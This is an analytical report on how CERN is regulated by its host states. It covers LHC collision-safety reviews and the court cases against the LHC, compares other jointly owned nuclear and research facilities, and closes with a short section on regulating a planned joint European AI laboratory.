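CERN also rehearses accidents. CERN's *Visite CDSE-LAB* (2024) lists a 2014 exercise that simulated a fire and the explosion of a radioactive target at ISOLDE, where CERN produces beams of radioactive atoms. French and Swiss authorities took part.

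### If CERN and a host state disagree

Under Article 10, France and Switzerland keep their existing right to take appropriate measures in the interest of their security, such as asking CERN to suspend the operation of its installations. A host could presumably do more, since the request is only an example. But the agreement does not give the authorities the power to order a temporary shutdown themselves, as they can at ITER.

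Article 10 also has a narrower purpose than it may seem. The French text uses *sécurité* for the interest that a host may protect, whereas the agreement's defined term for the safety of installations is *Sûreté*. A serious release of radioactivity would surely threaten a host's security, but a host would find it harder to invoke the article over a poorly shielded workshop or poor record-keeping at CERN.

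A radiation problem short of an emergency goes through the disputes procedure in Article 12. The parties first try to settle it amicably. If they fail, it goes to the President of the CERN Council, who can attempt a settlement or refer it to the Council, where France and Switzerland sit with the other member states. If that also fails, the dispute must go to a single arbitrator under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague. CERN cannot block arbitration, whereas ITER's founding treaty lets its members refuse it.

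The procedure has no deadlines, and Article 12 does not require CERN to stop the disputed activity in the meantime. The agreement contains no fines either, although Roy had pointed out in 2007 that treaties of this kind can include penalties.

Any party can leave the 2010 agreement with three years' notice, but none would gain much. A host state that left would lose its agreed visits and its right to certify CERN's rules, and the three older agreements that the 2010 one repealed might not come back into force. If CERN left, it would still need French and Swiss permits and somewhere to send its waste.

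In everyday operation, CERN's own radiation protection group can authorise installations that comply with CERN's rules and suspend those that do not, according to Widorski. The group had 47 staff in 2019. If the collective dose from a maintenance job exceeds its estimate by 50%, or an individual's dose exceeds its estimate by 30%, work stops until the group and the department reassess the job.

A committee must approve the plans for the jobs with the highest expected doses before work starts. Its chair is the director of accelerators, who is also responsible for getting the machines running again. This gives the committee authority over the people who do the work, but makes it only weakly independent. The French and Swiss authorities do not sit on the committee.

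### Doses to workers

The table uses figures from Forkel-Wirth and colleagues, with the higher dose bands combined. CERN aims to keep each worker's dose below 3 millisieverts a year, compared with the limit of 20.

| Year | People monitored | Recorded dose of zero | 0.1–0.9 mSv | 1.0–2.9 mSv | 3.0 mSv or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5,990 | 4,192 | 1,738 | 54 | 6 |
| 2010 | 6,969 | 5,418 | 1,514 | 37 | 0 |
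| 2014 | 9,580 | 7,616 | 1,816 | 147 | 1 |
| 2015 | 9,814 | 8,704 | 1,108 | 2 | 0 |

Nobody received 5 millisieverts or more in any year from 2006 to 2015. Doses rose in 2014, and to a lesser extent in 2013, because the accelerators were shut down for long-term maintenance and workers had to handle equipment that had become radioactive. Widorski counts two people, both experts, who exceeded the 3-millisievert objective during that shutdown, but the table shows only one for 2014. The objective applies to any twelve consecutive months, so the second person probably exceeded it over a period that spanned two calendar years.

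CERN predicted the doses for one later job closely. In the next long shutdown, workers dismantled equipment in the injection and extraction areas of the Booster, a small accelerator near the start of the chain. CERN had estimated that their collective dose, the sum of all the workers' doses, would be 5.9 person-millisieverts, and it was 5.4. The highest individual dose was 412 microsieverts, against an estimate of 400.

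About 1.5% of the people monitored at CERN in 2014 received at least 1 millisievert. Among all monitored workers in France in 2023, about 7.3% received between 1 and 20 millisieverts, according to ASN. The comparison overstates CERN's advantage because the French figures include exposure to natural radioactivity. Percentages also look low at any site that gives dosimeters to thousands of people who rarely enter a radiation area. The absence of high individual doses is better evidence of good protection than a low percentage.

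### Doses to neighbours

CERN estimates that no member of the public living near the site received more than 0.01 millisieverts from its operations in 2024. People receive about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources. CERN limits the public's dose from its operations to 0.3 millisieverts a year. French and Swiss law allow 1 millisievert, but that limit covers all regulated sources together.

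CERN expects its physics programme to grow, and it aims to keep public doses below 0.02 millisieverts a year until 2030. That is twice the ceiling it reported for 2024, but still a very small dose.

The figure comes from CERN, which in 2024 had 131 environmental monitoring stations, 35 of them for stray radiation. CERN also sends quarterly reports to France and Switzerland. The authorities place their own monitors on the site and measure radioactivity beyond the fence, so they do not have to rely on CERN's reports. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health (BAG) compares CERN's results with independent measurements in its annual report on environmental radioactivity. This comparison is the best evidence on the neighbours' exposure, and it can be made whether or not the authorities can give CERN orders.

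### Do the host states only advise?

The criticism is largely right about the start-up and daily operation of accelerators. The authorities can comment, make requests and withhold certification, but CERN decides whether to run the machine. The agreement's term "visit" is therefore more accurate than "inspection", which the French regulator uses in some of its reports. When the agreement took effect, ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities* (2011) claimed that the agreement allowed both authorities to "completely discharge their monitoring functions". This is fair if monitoring means finding out what CERN does and does not include the power to make it stop.

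The criticism is overstated for waste, imports, exports and the methods for estimating doses, because CERN needs approval from the host states' authorities for these. These powers also give the host states influence over what CERN does on its own site, because if CERN ignored their objections to a new installation, it would soon have to ask the same officials to take its waste.

Defenders of the arrangement can point to the low doses, to the review that led IRSN to ask about joggers, and to changes that make CERN's work easier without obviously reducing safety. For example, CERN developed, and both countries approved, a quicker way to clear components from areas where they are unlikely to have become radioactive. The agreement has not removed every difficulty of working in two countries. AKU (2025), a report by a German-language working group on environmental monitoring, mentions a talk at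 CERN in October 2025 on how the hosts' different laws complicate radiation protection.

The low doses are limited evidence that the agreement works. They were already low before 2011, under arrangements that CERN and its hosts thought inadequate, and CERN's hazards are fairly mild. Cooperation is also easiest when the operator and the regulator want much the same thing. A harder test would be an accelerator that CERN's members had already paid for but the authorities considered unsafe. CERN could legally start it before the arbitrator ruled, unless a host was willing to call the danger a threat to its security.

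## Who judged whether LHC collisions were safe?

CERN itself judged whether the collisions were safe. Some critics feared that LHC collisions might create a tiny black hole, or some other object, that would grow until it destroyed the Earth. CERN's management commissioned two reviews of this danger, published in 2003 and 2008, and a committee of outside physicists checked the second for CERN's Council. The French and Swiss radiation authorities were not responsible for this question. Their agreements with CERN, including the later Tripartite Agreement, cover radiation protection and the safety of installations. Opponents went to court in Hawaii, Strasbourg and Germany. No court stopped the LHC, and the judges who gave reasons did not try to settle the physics.

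### CERN's two reviews

Six physicists wrote the first review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). Only one worked at CERN, and the others came from institutes and universities in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany. The six found no basis for any conceivable threat.

Theorists kept speculating about black holes at the LHC's energies, and CERN commissioned an update. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reached the same conclusion. Four of its five authors belonged to CERN's theory division, and the fifth worked at a Russian institute. Its section on black holes relied on a much longer analysis, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). Michelangelo Mangano was also one of the review's five authors,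 so he was reviewing his own work on the most contested point.

The President of the CERN Council then asked the Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the Council, for an independent opinion. Five members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, read both documents. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* fully endorses the review's conclusions. In a statement five days before the first beam, CERN (2008) described the committee's 20 members as independent external scientists and said they had agreed unanimously. CERN's Director-General, Robert Aymar, called any suggestion of risk "pure fiction".

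### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some hit the Earth with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. Their energies can't be compared directly with the LHC's, because less of a cosmic ray's energy goes into making new particles. In the LHC, two protons meet head-on, so all their energy is available. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, most of its energy carries the debris forward and only about √(2*Em*) is available, where *E* is the cosmic ray's energy and *m* is the proton's mass expressed as energy, about 0.94 GeV. A cosmic ray therefore needs about 100 million GeV to match the LHC's design energy of 14,000 GeV.

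Ellis and colleagues calculate that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their working lives. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, about a billion.

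The cosmic-ray argument is stronger against some fears than others. One fear was that a collision might shift empty space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble that would expand and destroy everything in its path. Such a bubble would grow wherever it formed and however fast it was moving, so if collisions could create one, cosmic rays would have done so long ago.

Another fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets. Ellis and colleagues pointed to the Moon, which has survived heavy cosmic rays without an atmosphere to shield it, and to measurements from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York. Collisions of heavy nuclei there behaved like matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees, hot enough to break a strangelet apart. They expected LHC collisions to be at least as hot and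 therefore no more likely to make one.

### Slow black holes and old stars

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this comparison. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move very fast, and if it had no electric charge it could pass straight through the Earth. One made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. In that case, the Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is only weak evidence that LHC collisions are safe.

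For such a black hole to be dangerous, several unlikely things would all have to be true. Space would need extra dimensions of a peculiar kind, because otherwise gravity is far too weak for the LHC to make black holes. The black holes would have to last, although physicists expect them to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that nobody has observed directly. They would also have to lose their electric charge, because the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped and accumulated billions of charged ones without visible effect. The known way of losing charge depends on principles very close to those behind Hawking radiation, so a critic has to suppose that the black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate.

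Giddings and Mangano granted all this and asked what would happen next. If space and time together have seven or more dimensions, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. If they have only five or six, it could grow quickly. But then cosmic rays would also have made black holes in white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, and in neutron stars, which are denser still. Both kinds of star would stop even a fast-moving black hole, which would then consume its host long before the star reached the ages astronomers observe. Since old white dwarfs exist, the LHC cannot be making black holes that grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth.

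The 2008 safety conclusion does not automatically apply to CERN's next collider. The Scientific Policy Committee found the white-dwarf argument "entirely valid for the LHC" but said it would need further work for colliders of much higher energy. The neutron-star argument applies at higher energies, but in 2008 it still relied on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that needed confirmation. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider, about seven times the LHC's design energy.

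### How independent were the reviewers?

The 2008 review was less independent than the 2003 one. Ellis and colleagues call the 2003 group "a panel of independent experts" but do not describe themselves that way. The committee that checked their work was more independent, since its members worked outside CERN. But it also recommends CERN's scientific programme to the Council, so it was assessing the safety of experiments that it was its job to promote.

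The governments on CERN's Council could have asked their own experts, and at least one national parliament did. *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008) examined the black hole question for the research service of the German Bundestag. The paper was advice to members of parliament. No one outside CERN had to consent to the collisions in the way that the French regulator must consent to ITER's assembly.

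None of this makes the physics wrong. The main steps were public, and much of the evidence came from astronomy, where CERN has little influence. Outsiders could check the argument, but they had no way to compel an answer to their objections.

### The lawsuit in Hawaii

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the LHC. They sued CERN, the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, an American accelerator laboratory. They claimed that American agencies had helped build the machine without the environmental review that US law requires for a "major Federal action".

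In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that she had no jurisdiction because U.S. involvement in the LHC was not a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the stated construction cost, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's Council. The government had filed CERN's own 2008 review as evidence of safety, and three physicists had submitted a brief, but she did not need to decide whether any of them were right. She wrote that Congress had not passed the National Environmental Policy Act to let this debate proceed in federal court.

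CERN did not take part in the case. When the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment against it, the Swiss embassy told the court that CERN disputed jurisdiction because of how the plaintiffs had delivered the complaint. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) on a different ground, that Wagner had no standing to sue. It found that his fear was speculative and that the US government's failure to write an environmental report had not caused the alleged danger. A ruling in his favour would not have removed that danger either, because CERN ran the collider and was not a party to the case.

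### The application in Strasbourg

On 26 August 2008, two weeks before the first beam, a group of critics, mostly from Germany and Austria, applied to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Science 2.0's *Suit Alleges CERN in Violation of Human Rights*. The group, which included the German biochemist Otto Rössler, argued that CERN had not analysed the risk according to standard regulations, as Swissinfo's *Scientists throw spanner into Big Bang machine* reported, and that the experiment violated the right to life.

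The court refused to block the launch, but the right-to-life complaint was still pending, Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported. The judges had refused only interim measures, an emergency order that would have delayed the launch while they considered the complaint. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward* adds that they gave no reasons, so the refusal doesn't show what they thought of the physics. The LHC started on schedule, and it is unclear how the court eventually resolved the complaint.

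### The German Constitutional Court

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked German courts to order the German government, a member of CERN, to use its powers under international law to keep the LHC at energies that older accelerators had already reached. This was more promising than suing CERN, which is immune from German courts. The lower courts refused, and in February 2010 the Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint.

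Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) gave the fullest reasoning in any of these cases. It accepted that the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. If the harm would be apocalyptic in scale, current scientific knowledge must "practically" exclude it. The court also waived the usual requirement to finish the main proceedings in the lower courts first, because a ruling after that would have come too late if the complainant was right.

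Her case failed because she had not given a coherent account of how the disaster could happen. Some of her supporting ideas had never appeared in a scientific publication, and she wanted the government to disprove the warning empirically. The court refused to require this, since anyone could then stop any research by inventing a suitable danger. It distinguished her case from earlier nuclear power cases, in which nobody disputed that the deadly radioactivity existed.

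On the science, the court reviewed only the government's assessment, because judges do not replace that assessment with their own. It found the assessment adequate because the government had concluded that the LHC was safe, most specialists agreed, and even the dissenters claimed only that nobody had refuted their scenarios. A later German ruling went a little further. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, it called a hazard impossible given the current state of science, relying on CERN's own 2003 and 2008 reports.

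The Constitutional Court did not decide whether a state must protect people from dangers created by an international organisation to which it belongs. A win for the objectors would have had limited effect anyway, because Germany was one of 20 members on a Council that usually decides by simple majority. In both Hawaii and Germany, the objectors had to bring their case against a government that did not control the collider.

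### Can judges assess the experts?

In *The Black Hole Case*, the lawyer Eric Johnson (2009) thought these failures were a problem even if the LHC was safe. He observed that jurisdictional hurdles, including CERN's immunity, had kept every lawsuit from reaching an opinion on the merits, and he saw no sign that this would change. If a court did get that far, he argued, it would struggle to find a disinterested witness. CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, so most experts had careers to protect, and the rest might be biased by fear for their own lives.

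That is somewhat oversimplified. The central safety argument depends on measurements of the ages of white dwarfs, and the astronomers who make them have no great stake in the LHC. Johnson wanted courts to examine the people and methods behind a safety claim, including possible defects in the theory, faulty scientific work, credulity, neglect and bias. A judge could do this without mastering the physics, for example by asking why someone who co-wrote the black hole analysis also sat on the group that reviewed it.

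A related complaint is that the reasons for confidence kept changing. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists gave assurances in 1999 that later proved substantially mistaken. CERN's 2003 group then relied on Hawking radiation, and only in 2008 did physicists offer the layered argument that would hold without Hawking radiation. Scientists should improve their arguments in response to criticism, but CERN was just as certain in 2003, when its case was weaker.

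### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this worry into mathematics. They were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity as a whole. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they calculate it on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

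P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we still think disaster very unlikely, say one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, while the report's own estimate adds only about one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change it.

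The effect matters only when the claimed risk is tiny. The same allowance for error would lower a reported risk of 10% only to about 9.99%.

"Probing the Improbable" makes a reasonable assumption about flaws. It cites an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety argument for RHIC also had a flaw. It inferred that collisions were harmless partly from the Earth's survival. Five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

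Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from a flawed LHC safety argument would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance that the argument was flawed and a disaster followed would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure, and they wanted more analysis, by people from several disciplines, before the LHC went ahead.

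### The physicists' reply

CERN's 2008 review and the black hole analysis behind it came out a few months before this paper, so neither mentions it, but they contain material for a reply. Giddings and Mangano used several arguments, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one fails, and Ord and colleagues praise them for this. If the rapid-evaporation argument and the white-dwarf argument each have a one in 100 chance of being wrong, and the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. The white-dwarf argument also avoids most of Tegmark and Bostrom's objection, since we would still be here to notice if distant stars were missing.

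A physicist could also dispute the 0.15%, because a flaw in the safety argument would not by itself make the LHC dangerous. The extra dimensions would still have to exist, and gravity would have to become strong at just the energies the machine reaches. Those conditions are unlikely whether or not someone made a mistake about white dwarfs. This seems to me the weakest point in the critics' case, although Ord and colleagues are right that somebody should have written the estimate down.

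The broader objection is that such reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way a pencil could do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. The German court similarly asked for a coherent mechanism. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

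Ord and colleagues recommended that anyone assessing such a risk have others independently repeat the calculations, and appoint a "red" team to attack the case and a "blue" team to try to assess it objectively. At CERN, the Scientific Policy Committee's panel came closest to this, but its task was to give an opinion on two finished documents, and it faced no opposing team.

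## How are other jointly owned facilities regulated?

CERN could judge the safety of its own collisions partly because its members had made it an international organisation, immune from their courts. States that build a facility together can instead set up an ordinary company, or a consortium under EU law, and leave the host state's regulator and courts with their usual powers. European governments have done this for a research reactor in France, a neutron source in Sweden and a uranium enrichment business with plants in several countries. The European Commission's own nuclear laboratories do have immunity but also hold national licences.

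### The Institut Laue-Langevin

The Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) runs a 58-megawatt reactor in Grenoble, fuelled with highly enriched uranium, that produces neutron beams for studying materials. France and Germany founded it by treaty in 1967, and Britain joined in 1974. The treaty entrusts the reactor to a *société civile*, a non-commercial company under French civil law. Its owners are the CEA, the French research body CNRS, the German research centre at Jülich and the British funding agency UKRI. The *Sixth Protocol to the Convention of 19 January 1967* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2022), which the three governments signed in 2021, sets their shares of the governments' contributions at 34% for France and 33% each for Germany and Britain.

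Because the Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) is a company, it does not have the legal status of an international organisation, as Grammatico-Vidal notes. Its reactor is basic nuclear installation number 67, which the French government licensed by decree in 1994. According to ILL's *Rapport annuel réacteur haut flux*, the French regulator approves the safety report and operating rules and adds technical requirements. French law also governs the reactor's dismantling. The three governments must pay the full cost of dismantling in proportion to their contributions, and a government that leaves the treaty must settle its share.

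The latest periodic safety review shows how much the regulator can ask of ILL. In a July 2022 resolution, the regulator required ILL to strengthen the crane above the reactor against earthquakes. ILL shut the reactor on 9 July 2024 to do this work and to install fire sprinklers, and restarted it on 5 May 2025. The reactor ran for two periods of about nine weeks before ILL shut it again on 28 October for further improvements. It therefore ran for about four of the roughly sixteen months between the two shutdowns, with a budget of €104 million for 2025.

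The regulator caused only part of this downtime. ILL also used the shutdowns for ordinary maintenance, such as replacing a heat exchanger, and chose the dates to leave as much time as possible for experiments. In its annual report for 2025, ASNR praised the way ILL did the work. ILL was late with another task, reprocessing leftover tritium, which was due by 30 June 2025. Inspectors checked the new equipment that December and returned to the subject on 21 April 2026, according to ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 21 avril 2026* (2026).

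If ILL had refused to do the work, the regulator could have treated it like any French company. In July 2025, for example, the regulator served a formal notice on the fuel manufacturer Framatome over ageing equipment at an acid plant. Under French law, an operator that ignores such a notice can face financial penalties. ILL's neighbours are also better protected than ITER's, because the Paris Convention covers fission reactors.

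The foreign owners have kept paying for the reactor even though it is subject to French safety law. ILL can now plan to operate until the end of 2033, according to UKRI's *Green light to extend ILL operations until 2033*.

### The European Spallation Source

The European Spallation Source (ESS) in Lund, Sweden, is an accelerator that will fire protons at a rotating tungsten target to knock neutrons out of it. ESS expects to be in operation in 2028. ESS says it began as a Swedish limited company owned by the Swedish and Danish governments. The European Commission then established it, with eleven founding members, as a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, an EU legal form for research facilities with several member countries. The EU regulation on these consortia gives them tax exemptions but no immunity from courts or inspectors, and the host country's law applies where EU law and the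 consortium's statutes do not.

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *European Spallation Source (ESS)* describes a review that began in 2012, before the change of legal form, and will continue until ESS starts routine operation. ESS has to satisfy Sweden's Radiation Protection Act, the authority's regulations and the conditions of its permits. It also needed approval from an environmental court, which held a two-day hearing in April 2014, and building permits from the municipality. According to the European Spallation Source's *Licensing & Planning*, Lund's council first had to adopt a new plan for the site, which gave local government a say over a project that eleven countries would run.

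The Swedish regulator grants permission in stages:

| Stage | Decision |
|---|---|
| Construction | Conditional approval, July 2014 |
| Installation of the accelerator and target | Conditional permit, June 2017 |
| Trial operation of the ion source, where the beam starts | Permit, June 2018 |
| Trial operation of the whole accelerator | Permit, after an application in October 2023 |
| Commissioning with neutron production | Permit, valid for five years |
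| Routine operation | ESS must make a further application |

In June 2017 the regulator let ESS install equipment in the accelerator and target buildings, but wanted more information about how ESS classified equipment for safety. It approved that classification nearly four months later. Before allowing tests of the whole accelerator, it approved a six-person group to advise ESS on radiation protection, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

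The permits also expire. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority told ESS in a 2020 letter, *Tillstånd för verksamhet med joniserande strålning*, that the enclosed permit would need renewing after five years. The permit for neutron production also lasts five years, according to the European Spallation Source's *ESS granted permit for producing neutrons*. An operator with an expiring permit has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions, because it loses its permission if it does nothing. The regulator has approved every stage so far, though, so it is hard to know how it would treat a finished machine that it considered unsafe.

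ESS is a useful comparison for CERN because both run proton accelerators. ESS needs the regulator's permission before each stage, whereas CERN can start a machine while the French and Swiss authorities still have questions about its safety file. A national regulator can evidently license an accelerator. CERN's site crosses a border, which helps explain why it needs an agreement with two countries. The border is a weaker explanation for why neither country can withhold permission to start, because France and Switzerland could have asked for a joint right of consent.

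### Urenco

Urenco enriches uranium for power stations by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, which increases the share of the isotope that reactors burn. The same technology can produce uranium for weapons. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop it together in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970. In the treaty, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), the governments undertook to promote "joint industrial enterprises" that would run the plants commercially, rather than create an international organisation. Urenco became an English private limited company in August 1971. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the shares through other companies, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third.

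The governments supervise Urenco together only on matters such as weapons proliferation, secrecy and exports. They do this through a Joint Committee with one representative from each government, which decides unanimously and can issue binding directives to the companies. The committee also approves the location of major plants and considers changes in Urenco's ownership, but it is not involved in daily operations. Inspectors from Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

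None of the Treaty of Almelo's 17 articles deals with immunity or nuclear safety, so each plant comes under the ordinary safety law of the country where it stands. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses and inspects the plant at Capenhurst, and the Dutch authority ANVS does the same at Almelo. In their *Memorandum of Understanding on the Exchange of Information and Co-operation* (2024), the two regulators agreed to exchange information about their work. Urenco also has plants in Germany and the United States. In 1992 the British, Dutch and German governments signed a further treaty with the United States to extend the Almelo conditions on technology and proliferation to the American plant.

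Urenco's best-known failure was a security breach. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch contractor working on the centrifuges, took designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The governments' Joint Committee was already responsible for the treaty's rules on classified information, but its supervision did not stop him.

Britain's departure from Euratom was a milder test of the Treaty of Almelo. Euratom's inspectors lost their authority over British plants, and Britain needed its own agreement with the IAEA, which took effect on 31 December 2020, according to the UK government (2024). The treaty relies on whatever inspection procedures apply in each country's territory, including those under its own agreements with the IAEA, so an owner could leave Euratom and still keep its plant under international inspection.

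### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is a department of the European Commission with nuclear facilities at Ispra in Italy, Geel in Belgium, Karlsruhe in Germany and Petten in the Netherlands. It has the same immunity as the rest of the EU. Even so, Euratom's *Report on the implementation of the obligations under the Joint Convention* (2020) states that all of these facilities are subject to the host countries' safety, environmental and other legal requirements.

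According to the Joint Research Centre's *JRC Ispra Site Environmental Legal Statement* (2013), a 1959 agreement between Italy and Euratom exempts the Ispra site from "any administrative measures of constraint". The Commission applies workplace safety rules there under its own responsibility. It must tell Italy in advance about new plants, or changes to existing ones, that might involve a radiation risk, and Italy may then decide what precautions are necessary. The JRC says it follows the conditions in its Italian licences for radiation work but keeps to Italian limits on other environmental effects voluntarily. The 2020 report matches this on radiation but treats as binding some environmental rules that the JRC had called voluntary.

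Italy has used its licensing power often. The Joint Research Centre's *Licences and Authorisations Issued* (2013) lists 18 Italian decisions about Ispra between 1974 and 2011. They cover laboratories, a cyclotron, stores for nuclear material and radioactive waste, and road transport of radioactive material. Two withdrew reactor operating licences. The JRC's legal statement mentions no Italian right to inspect the site, so Italy's power to check compliance is less clear than its power to grant a licence.

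Unlike ITER and CERN, the EU has a permanent court of its own. Under the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities, the Court of Justice can authorise measures of constraint against EU property, and the EU's courts also hear claims for damage caused by its institutions. An Italian neighbour of Ispra generally cannot sue the Commission in an Italian court over a leak but can bring the claim in the EU's courts, whereas ITER's neighbours depend on the ITER Council for a remedy.

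Italy withdrew the operating licence for Ispra-1, one of Ispra's old reactors, in 1977. In 2019, 42 years later, responsibility for the reactor passed to an operator without immunity: Sogin, the Italian state company that dismantles the country's nuclear plants. According to the company's *Ispra-1 reactor*, dismantling could begin only after the Italian regulator, ISIN, had approved Sogin's application. France will likewise take over ITER once the organisation has made it ready for dismantling.

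### The spaceport in French Guiana

The European Space Agency, an international organisation, owns launch facilities on French soil at Europe's spaceport in French Guiana, while the French space agency, CNES, oversees launch safety. CNES's *Order regulating the operation of the facilities of the Guiana Space Centre* (2025) is a set of updated rules that France submitted to other European governments for review. It gives CNES the task of controlling the technical risks of preparing and carrying out launches, on the ground and in flight. France has granted more than 120 authorisations for launch systems since its 2008 space law, according to CNES's *French Space Operations Act (FSOA)*, and a launch company remains liable for damage to third parties even if it has followed the technical rules.

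CNES also helps to develop European rockets, so it is a less independent regulator than ASNR. The number of authorisations does not show how strict CNES is, because it excludes refusals. The French law also regulates launch companies, so we can learn little from it about what France could demand of the European Space Agency itself. The comparison below therefore leaves out the spaceport.

### The four powers compared

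| Facility and legal form | Who sets the rules | Who inspects | Who can stop work | Punishment and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, international organisation | France | French regulator, under a programme agreed with ITER | French regulator, by withholding consent or ordering a temporary stop | No fines or trials without a waiver; ITER's Council approves compensation |
| CERN, international organisation | CERN, with French and Swiss certification | French and Swiss authorities, on agreed dates and subjects | CERN; the hosts can ask it to suspend operation if their security is at stake | No fines; no court cases without a waiver |
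| ILL, French company | France | French regulator | French regulator | French penalties and courts; Paris Convention |
| ESS, EU research consortium | Sweden | Swedish regulator | Swedish regulator, by refusing or not renewing a permit | Ordinary courts |
| Urenco, English company | Each country with a plant | National regulators for safety; Euratom and the IAEA for nuclear material | National regulators; the Joint Committee on matters such as secrecy and exports | Ordinary courts |
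| JRC, European Commission department | Host countries for radiation; the Commission for workplace safety at Ispra | Host countries, on unclear terms at Ispra | Host countries, by refusing a licence, but not by force | EU courts |

A facility's legal form does not determine who sets the rules or who can stop work. ITER and CERN are both international organisations, but France has far more control over ITER. In both respects ITER is closer to ILL, a French company, because ITER's members agreed in the founding treaty to follow French nuclear law. CERN's members could have agreed to something similar.

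Legal form matters most in the last column. A regulator or an injured neighbour can take ILL, ESS or Urenco to an ordinary court, but can take ITER or CERN there only if the organisation waives its immunity. The JRC is an exception among the immune bodies because the EU has courts that can hear claims against it. Neighbours of an immune organisation can therefore still bring claims if its member states set up a court and give outsiders access to it.

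The table cannot show which arrangement is safest, because the hazards are too different and a power that a regulator has never used may still influence an operator. ITER and ILL are the closest comparison, since the same regulator applies the same law to both. In 2022 the regulator withheld consent for ITER's assembly and required ILL to reinforce its crane, and both operators complied. It has not needed to take either to court, so the record does not show how much difference ITER's immunity would make if ITER refused to comply.

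## What do proposals and current law say about regulating a joint AI project?

Most proposals for a joint AI project cover who would own and fund it in much more detail than who could regulate it. The project closest to opening is a European laboratory that seven governments launched in December 2026. It would be a company, apparently without immunity, so EU law would apply to it as to any other AI developer, but that law mainly covers models that a developer releases. No law in the EU, the United States or Britain requires a developer to get a regulator's consent before training a powerful model, whereas ITER needs such consent before assembling its reactor.

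### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for investors and needs too much computing power for universities. The first phase has more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million of support over five years. The governments plan to provide 100 million hours of AI chip time a year. Work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

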